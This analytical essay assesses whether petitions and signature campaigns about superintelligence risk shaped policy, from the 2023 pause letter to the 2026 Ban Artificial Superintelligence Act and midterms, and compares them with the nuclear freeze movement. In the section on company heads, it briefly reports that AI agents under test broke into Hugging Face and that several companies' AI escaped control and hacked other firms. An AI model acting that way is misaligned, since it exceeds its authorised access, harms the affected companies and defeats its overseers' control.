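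None of the large AI signature totals triggers an official response in Britain, because organisers collected the signatures on their own websites. Ekō's 340,000 signatures would be more than enough for a debate if they had all come from British citizens or residents signing on Parliament's site. Reaching Ekō's goal of a million would not meet the rules for a European citizens' initiative, which obliges the European Commission to reply. Organisers must register an initiative in advance and collect a million signatures from EU citizens, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. National authorities check the signatures.

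### What legislators' staff notice

American lawmakers rely on their staff to read messages from voters. In 2010, the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises Congress on how it works, surveyed about 260 congressional staff on how much different kinds of contact would influence a lawmaker who was undecided on an issue. Of those surveyed, 97 percent thought visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence, and 88 percent thought the same of individually written emails. About half thought so of identical form emails, and only around 1 percent expected those to have "a lot" of influence.

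These answers are close to what the Bayesian example predicts, but they are self-reports, and staff may find it more flattering to say that a personal visit moved them than that a pile of copied emails did. The political scientist Daniel Bergan tested how messages affected votes in New Hampshire, where health campaigners backed a bill to ban smoking in certain public places. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators, which raised support for the bill in that group by roughly 20 percentage points. But a New Hampshire representative has only a few thousand constituents and no personal staff, so a handful of emails is much more noticeable there than in Washington.

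Most people who have contacted Congress about superintelligence have used the easier methods. The Resistbot letters are prewritten, so an office that received 1,893 copies of one would probably treat them as a single campaign. Team Human's plan to sort signatures by congressional district should help, because legislators care most about their own voters. PauseAI UK's plan for local volunteers to write to their MP and then meet them comes closest to what the staff said would work.

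### The pause letter and the Bletchley summit

The pause letter of March 2023 failed to achieve its demand. No leading AI company stopped for six months, and no government made one stop.

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law published a response to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, disagreed with its more alarmist statements, and asked world leaders to hold a summit on AI. This is unusually good evidence of influence because the politicians named the letter they were responding to. However, they were already writing rules for AI, so the letter did not create their interest in the subject.

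The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI on May 30, 2023. Eight days later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first international AI safety summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

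The British government announced the summit only eight days after the statement, and it had already been moving in that direction. In April it had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On May 24, Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all signed the statement a few days later. Ministers had also seen what GPT-4 could do, and Sunak wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry. The statement probably made the announcement easier and put extinction higher on the agenda. If so, its influence came from a few hundred well-known signatories, since no mass petition about extinction existed at the time.

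### British lawmakers, one meeting at a time

ControlAI's staff wrote to British legislators, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Early in the campaign, ControlAI reported about 60 meetings and 20 signatures. The number of signatures later passed 100.

ControlAI gained one signature for every three meetings with legislators, a far higher rate than any mass petition can expect. At that rate, 100 signatures would have taken about 300 meetings. Legislators who accept a meeting are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade a third of Parliament this way.

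A legislator's signature helps a campaign for a new law more than a voter's does, because legislators vote on laws and can question ministers. Signing is also riskier for legislators, since opponents and journalists can hold it against them. But the risk was fairly low for Labour legislators, who were asking their own government to keep its 2024 manifesto promise to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models.

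ControlAI's meetings are the most plausible cause of these signatures, because the legislators signed a text that its staff had just shown them. The effect of the signatures is much less clear. More than 100 supporters are a small minority in a Parliament with 650 MPs and about 800 members of the House of Lords, and some of them sit instead in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government can ignore a minority of that size, especially when most of its members hold no office.

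### Why company heads called for a slowdown

The employees' statement of July 28, 2026 looks like the clearest success for a signature list. More than 1,200 people who work on advanced AI asked for the means to slow its development, and by September the heads of the leading companies were publicly calling for a slowdown.

In July, before both of these events, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to slow down or shut off dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The employees published their statement five days later, so their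 signatures can't explain the bill. The break-in could have prompted the bill, some of the signatures and the companies' change of tone.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that by early September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Common Dreams reported that Altman said in an interview that week that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security".

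*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending their investors' money so fast. A company that can't afford to keep competing has a reason to want everyone to slow down. But a company with this motive could also sincerely fear losing control of AI.

If the signatures had driven the change, the companies with the most signers should have moved furthest. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names Elon Musk, along with Amodei and Altman, among the technology leaders who disagreed with President Trump's resistance to more government oversight. Musk's company had hardly any signers, so pressure from signatures inside it can't explain his position.

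OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the employees' statement when it came out, so their leaders did not need the final signature count to persuade them. Some employees may even have signed because their managers approved. The list may still have influenced the companies by showing each one that its rivals' staff wanted the same thing, which would make it safer to call for a slowdown in public. Confirming this would require evidence from inside the companies, such as an executive's account of what changed their mind.

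### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released the full bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek worldwide agreements against it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders's office calls "the corporate death penalty".

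*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence more broadly than most petitions do. The term covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition includes human-level AI, so someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence because it left room for such systems might oppose the bill.

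In their announcement, Sanders and Casar justified the bill by citing the recent incidents, the use of AI to create new viruses, and the companies' earlier promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. They did not cite a petition. Sanders had been moving towards such a bill for months. He met privately with Yudkowsky and Soares in February, and in March he proposed blocking new data centres until Congress regulated AI. *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) described that proposal as part of a populist response to fears about the technology. Data centres were already unpopular before the July break-in, which gave him a much more dramatic argument.

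Petitions supporting the bill appeared after Sanders and Casar announced it. A Resistbot user wrote the most popular letter a week later, on September 10. The petition *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 833 supporters on Amendment, a site where voters send requests to election candidates. These totals are partly a result of political action, since signers were backing a bill that two senior politicians had already proposed.

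Some employees at leading AI companies took a greater risk than the petition signers by publicly endorsing a bill that would halt much of their employers' work. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A lawmaker should learn more from his statement than from an anonymous online signature, though a few employees can't show what most of their colleagues think.

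People who worry about superintelligence were not united behind the bill. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar also said that some people, including some in the technology industry, resisted a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That position is narrower than the companies' public calls for a slowdown might suggest. Trump repeated that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win the race with China.

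Democrats already disagreed about how far to regulate AI before the July incidents. *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, published by Roll Call in June 2026, described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules. That month, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributed the new bills to voters' worries about how AI would affect their communities, which suggests concern about jobs and data centres more than extinction.

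The House version of the bill is H.R. 10538. After the November elections, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that it was gaining support and that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive from New York, was helping to promote it. Moderate Democrats had not committed to it. The bill had not become law by early December, and if it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

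### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. In exit polling for NBC, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they could still have voted for the same party without it. NBC also named the issue and combined it with data centres, whereas hardly anyone mentioned AI when Gallup asked in July what the country's most important problem was.

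Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million in the campaign, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favour safety rules or attack the industry's political influence spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million. The opponents of regulation spent less even though they had raised more early in the campaign, and Leading the Future finished with over $20 million left. Before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. The safety side was not a grassroots movement either, as Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the largest network on that side.

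Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The biggest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First celebrating "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The safety groups' own results suggest a simpler explanation, the candidates' party. Of the candidates Public First backed that Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better.

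Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against ten politicians they linked to AI money, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both groups' lists. All ten lost. Nine were Republicans, and their party lost more than 40 House seats that year. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

Voters gave the clearest verdict on data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These votes are strong evidence of local opposition but only weak evidence of concern about existential risk, because data centres also affect electricity bills, water and the look of a town. Restricting construction could slow AI development, but voters may support a restriction for other reasons.

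The elections could matter more for their effect on legislation than as evidence of what voters think. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards and compulsory testing in early 2027, partly because lawmakers now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. Trump would still have to sign the law. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be the party's priority "on day one". Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that members of both parties were preparing for AI legislation. If such a law passes, the change of majority, the July break-in and anger about data centres would all be simpler explanations than the petitions, which campaigners will be tempted to credit.

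### The nuclear freeze campaign

Like the campaign about AI risk, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze began with a short text about a danger to humanity. In 1980, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither country would have to stop alone, and many AI campaigners now propose the same condition. Volunteers took the idea to town meetings, churches and city councils, and within two years it had become a national movement.

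| | Nuclear freeze | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 2.3 million, delivered in June 1982 | At most 643,000 worldwide on four public statements |
| Largest march | Up to one million people in New York on June 12, 1982 | Around 1,000 people in London on November 21, 2026 |
| Ballots | The freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it in 1982 | Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in 2026 |
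| Congress | The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one that October | Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 |

Unlike the petition and the march, the ballots showed politicians how many people opposed the freeze as well as how many supported it, and they put a direct question about nuclear weapons to voters. About 60 percent of those who voted on the question supported the freeze. However, the state votes were advisory and the House resolution was not binding. The resolution's opponents had also added a condition that could end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow.

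The two governments never adopted the freeze. President Ronald Reagan kept modernising the American arsenal, and new American missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983. The following year Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan. Many voters apparently agreed with the campaign but did not choose a president because of it.

Historians disagree about whether the campaign against nuclear weapons changed policy in less direct ways. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the worldwide movement, credits it with pushing Reagan towards arms talks and milder language. Reagan proposed new talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, as the campaign was spreading and a month before the New York march. Wittner also cites a government insider, Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser. McFarlane recalled that officials took the movement seriously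 as a threat to Reagan's re-election and to their weapons programme in Congress. Nobody has produced comparable testimony about an AI petition.

Other historians give most of the credit to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, to the pressure his military build-up put on the Soviet Union, or to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, including those the Dutch had petitioned against. By then the freeze campaign had lost most of its strength. The sociologist David Meyer argues that politicians had weakened it by adopting its language while supporting milder measures.

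The nuclear freeze campaign had large numbers of supporters by every measure, and historians still disagree about how much that support achieved. AI campaigners have far fewer signatures and marchers, and accidents, elections and company decisions could each have produced the same results. Campaigners could improve the evidence by copying the freeze campaign's state ballots. A vote on superintelligence itself would show officials how many people in one place support a ban and how many oppose it, which the 40 votes against data centres do not.
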